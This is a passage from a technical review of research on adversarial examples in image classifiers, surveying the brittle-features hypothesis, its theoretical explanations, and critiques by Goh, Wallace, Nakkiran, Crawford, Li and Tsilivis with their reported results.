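A fixed shift removes that possibility. With two classes, every cat is labelled "dog" and has a value of 0.9 on the feature, while every dog is labelled "cat" and has a value of −0.9. A network that relies on the feature learns to link it to the wrong class and gets every ordinary photograph wrong. A network could also fit all the training labels without the brittle features, by recognising the animal and naming the next class on the list, but it would then fail the test.

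Ilyas and colleagues measured the outcome of the competition by scoring each network against the correct labels and then against the shifted ones. They also repeated the experiment with perturbations made on an adversarially trained network.

| Network that supplied the perturbations | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

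When the perturbations came from a standard network, the new network mostly relied on them and gave the shifted answer much less often than the correct one. About 40% of its answers matched neither. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the new network learned from what the pictures show and so named the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues had expected this, because a perturbation of that size rarely changes the robust network's answer and so adds little that is typical of the target class. With random targets, training on the robust network's perturbations gave 25.2% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for the standard network's. Being small is therefore not enough for a perturbation to teach a network the classes, and the perturbations that teach them best are those that fool a standard network.

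### How shared features would explain transfer

If the data contain predictive brittle features, separately trained networks are likely to learn some of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature should then fool every network that relies on it, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

This implies that a network design that easily learns the brittle features of a ResNet-50 should do well when trained on fixed-shift images made with a ResNet-50, and that ordinary networks of that design should be easy to fool with examples made on a ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues tested five designs and found that those that did better when trained on the fixed-shift images were also easier to fool. The pattern held whether they counted any wrong answer as a successful attack or only the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

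Nakkiran designed perturbations that do not transfer, and networks could not learn the classes from them. Engstrom and colleagues added these perturbations to the comparison and found that they fell on the same trend line.

The sample of five designs is small, and the result is a correlation. Designs that process images much like a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures whether the shared patterns are properties of the photographs or, as Buckner suggested, artefacts of similar processing. The experiment supports the claim that transfer depends on shared features, but it can't show where those features come from.

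The account also fits some of the uneven transfer between standard and adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues found that examples made on a standard network barely harmed an adversarially trained one, which makes sense if the robust network ignores the features that those examples alter. Examples made on a second robust network did more harm, which is expected if the two robust networks rely on similar features. Weak transfer between standard networks is harder to explain. It fits the account only if the photographs contain many brittle features and each standard network learns a somewhat different selection of them.

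### Why a network can learn from perturbations

It is still odd that a network can learn what a cat looks like from faint noise added to other pictures. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first mathematical explanation, for a very simple network. The network has one hidden layer and two classes, y = ±1, and trains for an unlimited time in infinitely small steps. The explanation also requires the training inputs to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two resemble each other much.

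Under these conditions, an earlier theorem says that the trained network classifies a new input z by the sign of

$$B(z)=\sum_{n}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle ,$$

where $\langle x_n,z\rangle$ measures the similarity between z and a training input, and the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive. In effect, the network compares z with every training input, and adds or subtracts each similarity according to that input's label. The most effective ℓ2 perturbation towards a target t = ±1 is then

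$$\eta=\varepsilon\,t\,\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}.$$

So the perturbation is a blend of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted. A blend of thousands of photographs can look like noise and still contain a lot of information about both classes.

A second network trained on the perturbed inputs has a decision function with two parts. One comes from the original inputs with their false labels. The other comes from the perturbations and equals B(z) times a positive constant, so it is a scaled copy of the first network's rule. If the targets are random, the false labels tend to cancel, while the perturbations all push the same way once their labels are taken into account. For a test input that slightly resembles every training input, the false labels contribute at most on the order of d/N, and the perturbations on the order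 of d/√N, where d is the number of input values and N is the number of training inputs. With enough training data, the perturbations therefore determine the second network's classification. The argument can fail for inputs that closely resemble a few training examples and have little in common with the rest.

The theorem also assumes a much weaker attacker than a real one. To keep the perturbed inputs nearly orthogonal, the attacker's budget must shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the budget is less than 1/200 of a typical one, ignoring constants.

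*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes the restrictions on the data and the budget. The attack is a single gradient step of any size, and training can stop at any time. But the hidden layer has to be very wide, so that individual weights barely move during training. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values, and that square alone is about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image. In tests on synthetic data, however, about 100 hidden units were enough. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training inputs plus a small remainder, but inputs similar to the attacked one now get more weight.

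Their main result is that the two networks give the same answer for an input if two formulas that approximate the networks' outputs are both far enough from zero and have the same sign. An input is more likely to meet these conditions if it resembles the training examples of one class and differs from those of the other. The theorem doesn't prove that most real photographs meet them.

Both papers explain how one network can copy another's decisions through perturbations, whether or not those decisions are good. In one of the 2024 experiments by Kumano and colleagues, the original training data were random noise with random labels, so no feature could predict the label of a new input. A network trained on other noise, with perturbations added, still reproduced those labels with 99% accuracy. Perturbations can therefore pass on memorised labels as well as real regularities. The photograph experiments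 are evidence of real regularities because neither network had seen the test images.

The theory also does little to explain brittleness, since Kumano and colleagues state that they do not consider whether the features in the perturbations are robust. Their theorem on perturbed natural inputs explains success with random targets. They extend it to reversed labels only by assuming that standard networks concentrate on non-robust features, which is part of what the fixed shift is supposed to show. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with ℓ2 attacks, networks reached 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with a fixed shift. The fixed shift worked less reliably on handwritten digits, giving 38.4% with ℓ2 attacks and 10.3%, about the level of guessing, with ℓ∞ attacks. With attacks that changed only a few pixels, accuracy was 0.71%, so low that the network had presumably learned the shifted labels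 from the visible digits.

### A mismatch between two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs of two classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the inputs vary in each direction. Standard training here means finding the μ and Σ that make the data most likely. The resulting classifier predicts the sign of

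$$x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu .$$

When the directions vary independently, the classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. A direction with a small difference between the classes can get a large weight if it varies little within each class.

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements. The first, $x_1$, has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. The second, $x_2$, has a mean of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Alone, $x_1$ gives the right class 84.1% of the time and $x_2$ 97.7%. The standard classifier gives them weights of 1 and 20 and reaches 98.7%. If an attacker moves the input by an ℓ2 distance of 0.3, accuracy drops to 32.6%. That distance is less than a third of the mean of $x_1$, but it is enough to move $x_2$ from 0.2 to −0.1.

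The problem arises because the attacker and the classifier measure distance differently. Under the attacker's norm, a step of 0.3 has the same length in every direction. The classifier in effect uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures length in standard deviations, so the same step has length 0.3 along $x_1$ and 3 along $x_2$. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a step is short under the attacker's norm but long under the classifier's measure.

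The theorem makes this precise for an attacker who pays a penalty, set by a constant C, for larger perturbations. When Σ is diagonal with variances $\sigma_i^2$ in d directions, the attack raises the loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2-d .$$

With C = 200, the example's variances of 1 and 0.01 give an increase of 3.01. Two variances of 0.505, which have the same total, would give an increase of only 0.04. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the two measures of distance then differ only by a constant factor.

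The means do not appear in this formula. The loss in the theorem is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how atypical an input is of its own class. The attacker tries to maximize this loss, which does not necessarily push the input towards the other class. The theorem therefore describes how sensitive the fitted model is. Whether the sensitive direction also predicts the label, and whether the attack causes errors, depends on the means, as in the calculation for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

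A further theorem describes adversarial training on the same problem. The fitted mean stays at its true value, but the fitted covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where I is the identity matrix, which has equal variance in every direction, and λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. The theorem guarantees this for small enough budgets and limits the average squared size of the perturbations instead of the size of each one. The formula also holds for the example at a budget of 0.3, where λ is about 9.2. The fitted variance of $x_1$ then rises from 1 to 1.21, and that of $x_2$ from 0.01 to 0.147. Adversarial training thus makes the classifier treat the precise measurement as if it were much noisier than it is.

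| Classifier | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 20 | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.83 | 1.36 | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Uses $x_1$ only | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 75.8% |

The adversarially trained classifier still uses the brittle measurement, but much less, and it does better under attack than a classifier that ignores the measurement. It loses eight points on unmodified inputs because it gives up some of the useful information in that measurement. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, meaning a preference for certain features that does not come from the data.

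The model may also explain why perturbations that fool standard networks look meaningless. The direction that changes the standard classifier's score fastest is 76 degrees away from the line joining the two class means, and adversarial training reduces this angle to 47 degrees. A third theorem shows that adversarial training always reduces the angle when the means are in the least favourable position. Attacks on the robust classifier therefore tend to move an input more directly towards the other class, which would explain why attacks on robust image networks often produce changes that people can recognise.

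### From the experiments to the claim

The case that adversarial examples come from predictive features needs five steps.

1. Networks trained only on perturbed images with the attacker's labels classify ordinary photographs well above chance. This is a measurement.
2. In the fixed-shift data, only the perturbations could have taught them the right classes. Visible content favours the wrong answer, and perturbations from a robust network do not have the same effect.
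3. The perturbations therefore contain patterns that predict the class of new photographs.
4. The original network relies on those patterns, and the attack fools it by changing them.
5. Standard training adopts the patterns because they are useful, and it produces a more stable network when they are missing.

The fourth step is the least secure. A perturbation might contain a predictive pattern while some other part of it is mostly responsible for fooling the network. The transfer results make this less likely, since learning from perturbations and being fooled by them are correlated. The rewritten images only partly support the fifth step, since they gave much less robustness than adversarial training did.

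None of the five steps mentions people, so the claim that people do not share these features needs separate evidence, which is mostly how the images look. A perturbed image of a cat labelled "deer" still looks like a cat, and the control images labelled "frog" still look like trucks. Ilyas and colleagues did not test human observers.

A change to a feature can also be invisible when the feature itself is not. An attacker might alter the texture of fur too slightly for anyone to notice, and a network might respond strongly, even though people use the same texture to recognise cats. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) accept that networks learn predictive, brittle features, but argue that these depend on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, the claim about people could be wrong even if the first five steps are correct.

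## Challenges to the brittle-features experiments

Critics have challenged both experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. The experiment with relabelled photographs has held up well as evidence that brittle patterns predict the label. The experiment with rewritten photographs is evidence that those patterns cause the brittleness, but its result holds only for small perturbations.

The first challenges appeared in August 2019 in the online journal *Distill*, which invited researchers to comment on the study and its authors to reply. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each rebuilt the relabelling experiment and got it to work. No attempt at replication failed. The overview also notes a risk peculiar to this field, which is that researchers must attack the networks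 they are testing, and even careful ones can use a weak attack by accident.

### Other sources of information in the relabelled photographs

Goh tested how much of the random-target accuracy could come from the faint traces of robust features that an attack leaves in the images. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, each a weighted sum of pixels. Because these features are linear, Goh could calculate that they stay useful under any ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.25. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten features. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

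*Robust Feature Leakage* compares this with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result of Ilyas and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 networks reached 63.3%. With 63.3% as the total and 10% expected from guessing, robust features account for at least a quarter of the accuracy above chance. The share could be larger, because a deep network might extract robust features that a linear classifier can't.

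With the fixed shift, where robust features point to the wrong class, the same test gave 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh found no leakage there and concluded that brittle features plausibly account for most of the accuracy. The random-target result is therefore weaker evidence for brittle features than it first appeared, and the main evidence is the fixed-shift result.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised a different doubt by showing that networks can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it still made many mistakes, then relabelled the training images with its predictions and removed every image it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 images, all unaltered and wrongly labelled, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary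 test set.

Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits.

Wallace argued that the perturbation experiments are a special case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. A trained network chose the wrong labels, so the labels contain information about that network. That information need not reflect real patterns in the data. Wallace assigned random labels to 32 random points in a plane, trained a small network to fit them, and trained a second network on adversarial examples made for the first. The second network gave 23 of the original points their original random labels.

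Engstrom and colleagues accept that the new network imitates the old one, but argue that this supports their account. The experiments work even when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights and must be copying features. Those features help it classify new photographs only if they also predict the class in those photographs. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because of the green background. A second network trained on its labels would then learn to associate green with frogs, which is a real, if crude, regularity in the photographs.

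One difference between the two experiments favours Ilyas and colleagues. In Wallace's data, a model can learn from which photographs received which wrong label, because a horse labelled "frog" probably has something in common with frogs. The fixed shift removes that information by labelling every cat "deer", whether or not it resembles one, so only the perturbations can connect the images with the right classes. Wallace showed that a model can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but that does not explain the fixed-shift result.

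### Perturbations that fool one network and teach nothing

Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples that contain no predictive features. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into an "airplane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky, and that would be a real cue. To avoid such cues, Nakkiran trained ten more networks, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, of the same design as the attacked network f. The attack then minimised

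$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The first term gets smaller as the attacked network f moves towards predicting the target class t, and the second gets smaller as the other ten networks become more confident in the correct class y. The attack therefore searches for a change to the input that makes f misclassify it while the other ten still classify it correctly.

Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a newly trained network that had not been used to make them, then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with the same perturbations. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255. The ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used. Figures are percentages.

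| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the images, correct labels | Same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool the network they target but hardly ever fool other networks. A network trained on the perturbed images learns the shifted labels from the visible content and almost never gives the right class.

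However, these perturbations may still contain features. The second term rewards the attack for making the other networks more confident in the original class, so it may strengthen brittle features of that class. In the fixed-shift data, those features would predict the shifted label and help push accuracy below 10%. Random targets avoid this problem because the new label is then unrelated to the original class. With random targets, Crawford and colleagues got 11.3% accuracy, about the level of guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. The perturbations therefore do lack useful information about the target class.

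Engstrom and colleagues accepted that these examples are bugs, but rejected the suggestion that ordinary attacks add only traces of predictive features. If that were so, they argued, a network trained on such data would mostly learn the shifted labels from the visible content. In their own ℓ2 experiment, the network mostly gave the correct labels instead. But in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ replication with ordinary PGD, the network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct label 23.7%. Brittle features are still learnable in that case, since 23.7% is well above the near-zero accuracy of a network that follows only the visible content, but whether they outweigh that content depends on the attack.

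### Measuring the share of adversarial bugs

Nakkiran's bugs came from an attack designed to find them, so they don't show how many bugs ordinary attacks find. To measure this, Crawford and colleagues train four more networks for each one they attack, using the same design and data but different random starting weights. They average the four networks' output probabilities and compare the averages for the original and the attacked image.

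The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Some networks give more confident answers than others, which makes all distances larger. To correct for this, Crawford and colleagues divide by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{\text{distance between the outputs for the original and the attacked image}}{\text{average distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the two classes}}.$$

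Suppose an attack makes one network label a cat as a dog. A value of 1 means the other four networks' outputs change as much as they do between an ordinary cat and an ordinary dog. A value near 0 means they barely change, so the perturbation exploits something specific to the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues treat high values as a sign that the attack altered predictive features, and low values as a sign of a bug.

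They checked this reading in two ways. First, they trained networks on perturbations that do not transfer, as described above. With the fixed shift, accuracy was 7.8%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary perturbations. Ordinary perturbations gave 43.7% in the original study, so the effect replicated but was weaker. Second, they randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the attacked images. Predictive features should survive these changes, because the networks train on images altered in the same ways. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Of those built not to transfer, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

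The next table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with standard training on CIFAR-10. The shares in the third and fourth columns count only successful attacks. The last column multiplies the share at the 0.10 threshold by the share of images that the network gets wrong under attack, which gives an approximate share of all test images.

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Successes below 0.01 | Successes below 0.10 | Bugs among all test images |
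|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% | about 22% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% | about 38% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% | about 14% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | about 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs by the looser threshold, but almost none are at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a predictive feature, and that gradient attacks tend to alter predictive features once the budget is large enough. A network trained on photographs of house numbers showed the same pattern. The share of successful attacks that were bugs fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

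This supports the claim that standard attacks at standard budgets mostly exploit features that several networks share. The bugs that PGD finds at 3/255 still exist at 8/255, because every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. At 8/255, PGD finds another change that lowers its loss further. Nakkiran's attack, which is designed to find bugs, succeeded on 98.6% of images at 8/255. If networks stopped using brittle features, attackers could still exploit bugs.

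The measure is sensitive to the choice of threshold, which changes the share of bugs at 1/255 from 23.1% to 64.3%. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds of example probably lie on a continuum. The measure may also overstate the share of bugs at small budgets. A very small perturbation might alter a shared feature just enough to flip an image close to one network's decision boundary while hardly changing the average output of the others, and the measure would count that as a bug. High values are ambiguous too, because networks of the same design could share a processing artefact, as Buckner suggested.

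Adversarial training reduces both kinds of vulnerability. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified far fewer images under attack at 8/255, and 36.6% of the successful attacks fell below the 0.10 threshold. That share dropped to 3.5% at 32/255, where robust accuracy was 1.4%.

### Training that removes bugs but not brittle features

If bugs and brittle features are separate weaknesses, some change to training might fix one and leave the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) appears to do this. It changes the training objective, but unlike adversarial training it perturbs the network's weights and leaves the images alone:

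$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\nu\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\nu,x,y)\Big].$$

Here ν is a small change to the weights θ. The objective favours flat solutions, which are weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. Its inventors wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found that sharpness-aware minimization also makes networks more stable. Their main example used an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, or about 0.13.

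| Training | Unmodified images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Adam optimiser) | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sharpness-aware | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Their explanation is that perturbing the weights makes a network rely more on robust features. A layer that computes Wx from its input x produces Wx + Wδ when the input changes by δ, and Wx + νx when the weights change by ν. Both changes shift the output slightly, so a network that tolerates one may tolerate the other.

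They also proved a version of this for a linear classifier. One robust feature matches the label with probability p, and n weak features each lean towards the correct class by a small amount η, with a standard deviation of 1. Let $W_R$ be the weight on the robust feature divided by the total weight on the weak ones. The three training methods give

$$W_R^{\text{standard}}=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta},\qquad W_R^{\text{adversarial}}=W_R^{\text{standard}}\cdot\frac{\eta}{\eta-\varepsilon},\qquad W_R^{\text{SAM}}\approx W_R^{\text{standard}}\Big(1+\tfrac23\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

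All the formulas favour the robust feature at least as much as standard training does, but by very different amounts. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the ratio, while SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. These figures are not fully comparable, because ε limits changes to inputs in adversarial training and changes to weights in SAM. But doubling the ratio with SAM would take an ε of about 1.2, and the approximation holds only when ε is small. The theorem shows that SAM shifts weight toward the robust feature, but not by enough to explain the rise from 3.4% to 25.4%.

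Crawford and colleagues tested the explanation directly on CIFAR-10. They searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the attacked network's answer, following only the gradients of other, separately trained networks, so the perturbation had to alter something the networks share. Its average size was 0.013 per pixel value (about 3/255) for both standard training and SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) for adversarial training. ℓ2 perturbations showed the same pattern, averaging 0.38 for both standard training and SAM, and 1.61 for adversarial training. So Zhang and colleagues were right that SAM makes networks more stable, but in these networks it did not make the features more robust.

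SAM's benefit came from removing bugs. At 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. In every 100 test images, bugs therefore fell from about 22 to 6, while attacks on shared features rose from about 12 to 15. At 5/255 and above, SAM did not improve robust accuracy. Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual adversarial examples and found that bugs sit in narrow dips, while examples that alter predictive features sit in regions about as smooth as those around ordinary photographs. That would explain why SAM, which penalizes sharpness, removes bugs.

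These results may also explain the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured. Their perturbation limit of 0.13 is a third of the average ℓ2 perturbation that Crawford and colleagues needed to change shared features, so many of the attacks that SAM prevented were probably bugs. The two studies used different networks and training settings, so this is only an inference.

### Brittle features under other learning methods

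Another objection is that a pattern can help a classifier without being a real feature of the images. For example, an attacker can plant a meaningless mark on the training photographs of one class, and a classifier will learn to use it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a truly useful feature should help under several learning methods, as the features people use presumably do.

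They compared ordinary supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that don't:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches of an image.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise that researchers have added.

After each of the four kinds of training, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representations and measured its accuracy. For each set of features, they divided the accuracy from images rewritten to contain those features by the accuracy from the original photographs. The score was the lowest of the four ratios.

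On CIFAR-10, features from a robust network scored 0.791 and those from a standard network scored 0.307. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. There, the standard network's features scored 0.645 with supervised learning, 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts that work for one learning method.

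The results show that brittle features are harder to learn without labels, but these features may still predict the class. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it correlates with the label, regardless of the method used to find it. Learning to fill in hidden patches does little to make a network represent a faint pattern spread over the whole image. If the network discards the pattern, the linear classifier cannot recover it.

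The way the images were made may also partly explain the low scores. As in the control experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, an image rewritten with a standard network's features may still look like a truck but carry the label "frog". A method that learns without labels will mainly represent the truck, because the pattern that matches the label is weaker, and representing the truck does not help the linear classifier predict the label. Images that carry a robust network's features look more like their label, so they do not have this problem.

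Li and colleagues have stronger evidence that brittle features depend on the learning method. They extracted brittle features from a contrastive network and used them to train new networks, which reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with supervised learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained with different learning methods, even when the design was the same.

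Attacks that do not target the classification loss can still lower classification accuracy. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered it only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When Li and colleagues instead attacked a simpler objective, which pushes an image's internal representation away from its original position, accuracy fell to 33.2%. A direct attack on cross-entropy, the classification loss, lowered it to 0.8%.

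The learning method's effect on transfer complicates the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues. If transfer depended only on which brittle features the photographs contain, the learning method should matter less. The photographs seem to contain many such features, and the training objective influences which of them a network uses.

### False robustness in networks trained on altered images

The most damaging challenge concerns the rewritten photographs that were supposed to make standard training stable. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) initially wanted to improve on these photographs. They adjusted the training images directly to make the resulting classifier as robust as possible, instead of filtering photographs through a robust network.

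This would normally require training a new network after every adjustment. To avoid that, they used kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new image by comparing it with all the training images:

$$\hat f(x)=K(x,X)^\top K(X,X)^{-1}Y.$$

X and Y are the training images and labels, and K measures the similarity between images. With a suitable K, the formula describes an infinitely wide neural network after training. The formula shows directly how each training pixel affects each prediction. The method attacks a batch of photographs with PGD, changes the training images and labels to reduce the loss on the attacked batch, and repeats. The altered images look much like the originals.

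Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on these images and on images made with the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues. The table shows their accuracy results, in per cent, for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training images | Training method | Unmodified test images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised by kernel regression | Standard | 72.10 | 67.03 | 0.00 |
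| Filtered through a robust network | Standard | 59.15 | 52.91 | 0.00 |
| Original | Adversarial | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

Standard training on either set of altered images seems to beat adversarial training easily under PGD, but its robustness disappears under AutoAttack. The other three network designs tested also scored below 1% on both sets.

PGD overestimates the robustness of these networks because they are extremely confident. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, cross-entropy is almost zero and hardly changes with the image. Its gradient then gives PGD no useful direction, even if a small change to the image would produce a wrong answer. Only one of AutoAttack's four attacks follows this gradient. On the network trained on optimised images, that attack left accuracy at 66.33%, while each of the other three, used alone, reduced it to 0.03% or less.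 Accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, when the training loss had already reached zero and further training was making the network more confident but not more robust.

Ilyas and colleagues had partly guarded against this by also attacking their network with a loss that compares the correct class's score with the highest rival score. This loss does not flatten out in the same way. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the attack did no better than PGD, leaving accuracy at about 48%. But when Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks on the images Ilyas and colleagues had published and attacked them with AutoAttack at almost the same budget, accuracy was only 7.2% to 26.3%, depending on the network's design.

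Different training settings probably account for much of this gap. Tsilivis and colleagues trained for 2,000 passes without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images. Li and colleagues trained networks on filtered images and found that accuracy under ℓ2 AutoAttack was 8.24% without augmentation, 19.49% with random flips and crops, and 20.76% when colour changes were added. The results with augmentation are close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for PGD with a budget of 0.5. So the original ℓ2 result depends on the training recipe as well as the images, and was not simply a product of weak attacks.

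### The budget at which the data are no longer enough

The table shows the main results for standard training on photographs filtered through a robust network. Where the same study also reports results for adversarial training on the original photographs, the table includes them for comparison. All figures are accuracies under attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The networks differ between studies, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

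| Budget | Attack | Filtered images, standard training | Original images, adversarial training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.25 | PGD | 48.2% | 82.5% | Ilyas and colleagues |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 18.9% | – | Li and colleagues |
| ℓ∞, 3/255 | PGD | 42.2% | 83.2% | Crawford and colleagues |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 12.4% | – | Li and colleagues |
| ℓ∞, 5/255 | PGD | 9.3% | 78.8% | Crawford and colleagues |
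| ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD | 2.0% | 61.6% | Crawford and colleagues |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 0.0–0.4% | 19.0–35.4% | Tsilivis and colleagues |

Changing only the images makes standard training more stable at small perturbation budgets. The PGD results may be too high because Crawford and colleagues attacked the cross-entropy loss, but the AutoAttack result at 4/255 is well above the 0% that Li and colleagues found for standard training on the original photographs. The benefit shrinks quickly between 3/255 and 5/255 and is essentially gone at 8/255, where adversarial training still works. Results were similar for photographs of house numbers. At 8/255, filtering them raised robust accuracy from 4.0% to 12.7%, while adversarial training reached 63.2%.

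This limit does not apply to all data. Standard networks stay robust on Nakkiran's black and white squares unless they overfit wrong labels, so data can be enough for robustness when the classes are far apart and the labels are clean. None of these studies found a set of training photographs that makes standard networks robust to perturbations of 8/255.

Li and colleagues take the failure as a sign that brittle features are not the only cause of vulnerability, and that the model itself also needs protection. If they are right, most successful attacks on a network trained on filtered images should be bugs. Crawford and colleagues found that at 8/255 only 9.6% of these attacks fell below the 0.10 threshold and so counted as bugs. The rest also changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same images, which Crawford and colleagues give as part of their evidence that such networks go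 back to using brittle features.

To check whether the new network used robust features, Crawford and colleagues repeated the filtering with it in place of the robust network. If it used them, the resulting images should have resembled the photographs whose features they copied. Instead, they mostly resembled the random photographs the procedure started from, as they do when the filter is a standard network. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to robust features being partly made up of brittle ones, so filtering cannot separate the two. Standard training can then fit the filtered images using the brittle parts, and nothing in its objective penalizes that.

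## How average-case training and cross-entropy can produce brittleness

Averaging the loss over unmodified images is a better-supported explanation for brittleness than cross-entropy, because on some data the most accurate classifier must be brittle.

### A task in which accuracy requires brittle cues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, show this with an invented task. It has two equally common classes, y = ±1, and each input consists of one strong cue and d weak ones:

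$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong cue gives the right class 95% of the time, while a single weak cue does so only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak cues has a mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

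Now let an attacker change every cue by up to 0.06. The average of the weak cues moves from 0.03 to −0.03, so it gives the right class only 0.13% of the time. The strong cue moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign.

The table compares three classifiers that read only the sign of the strong cue, with confidence set as well as possible for unmodified inputs.

| Cues used | Accuracy | Average cross-entropy | Accuracy under attack | Average cross-entropy under attack |
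|---|---|---|---|---|
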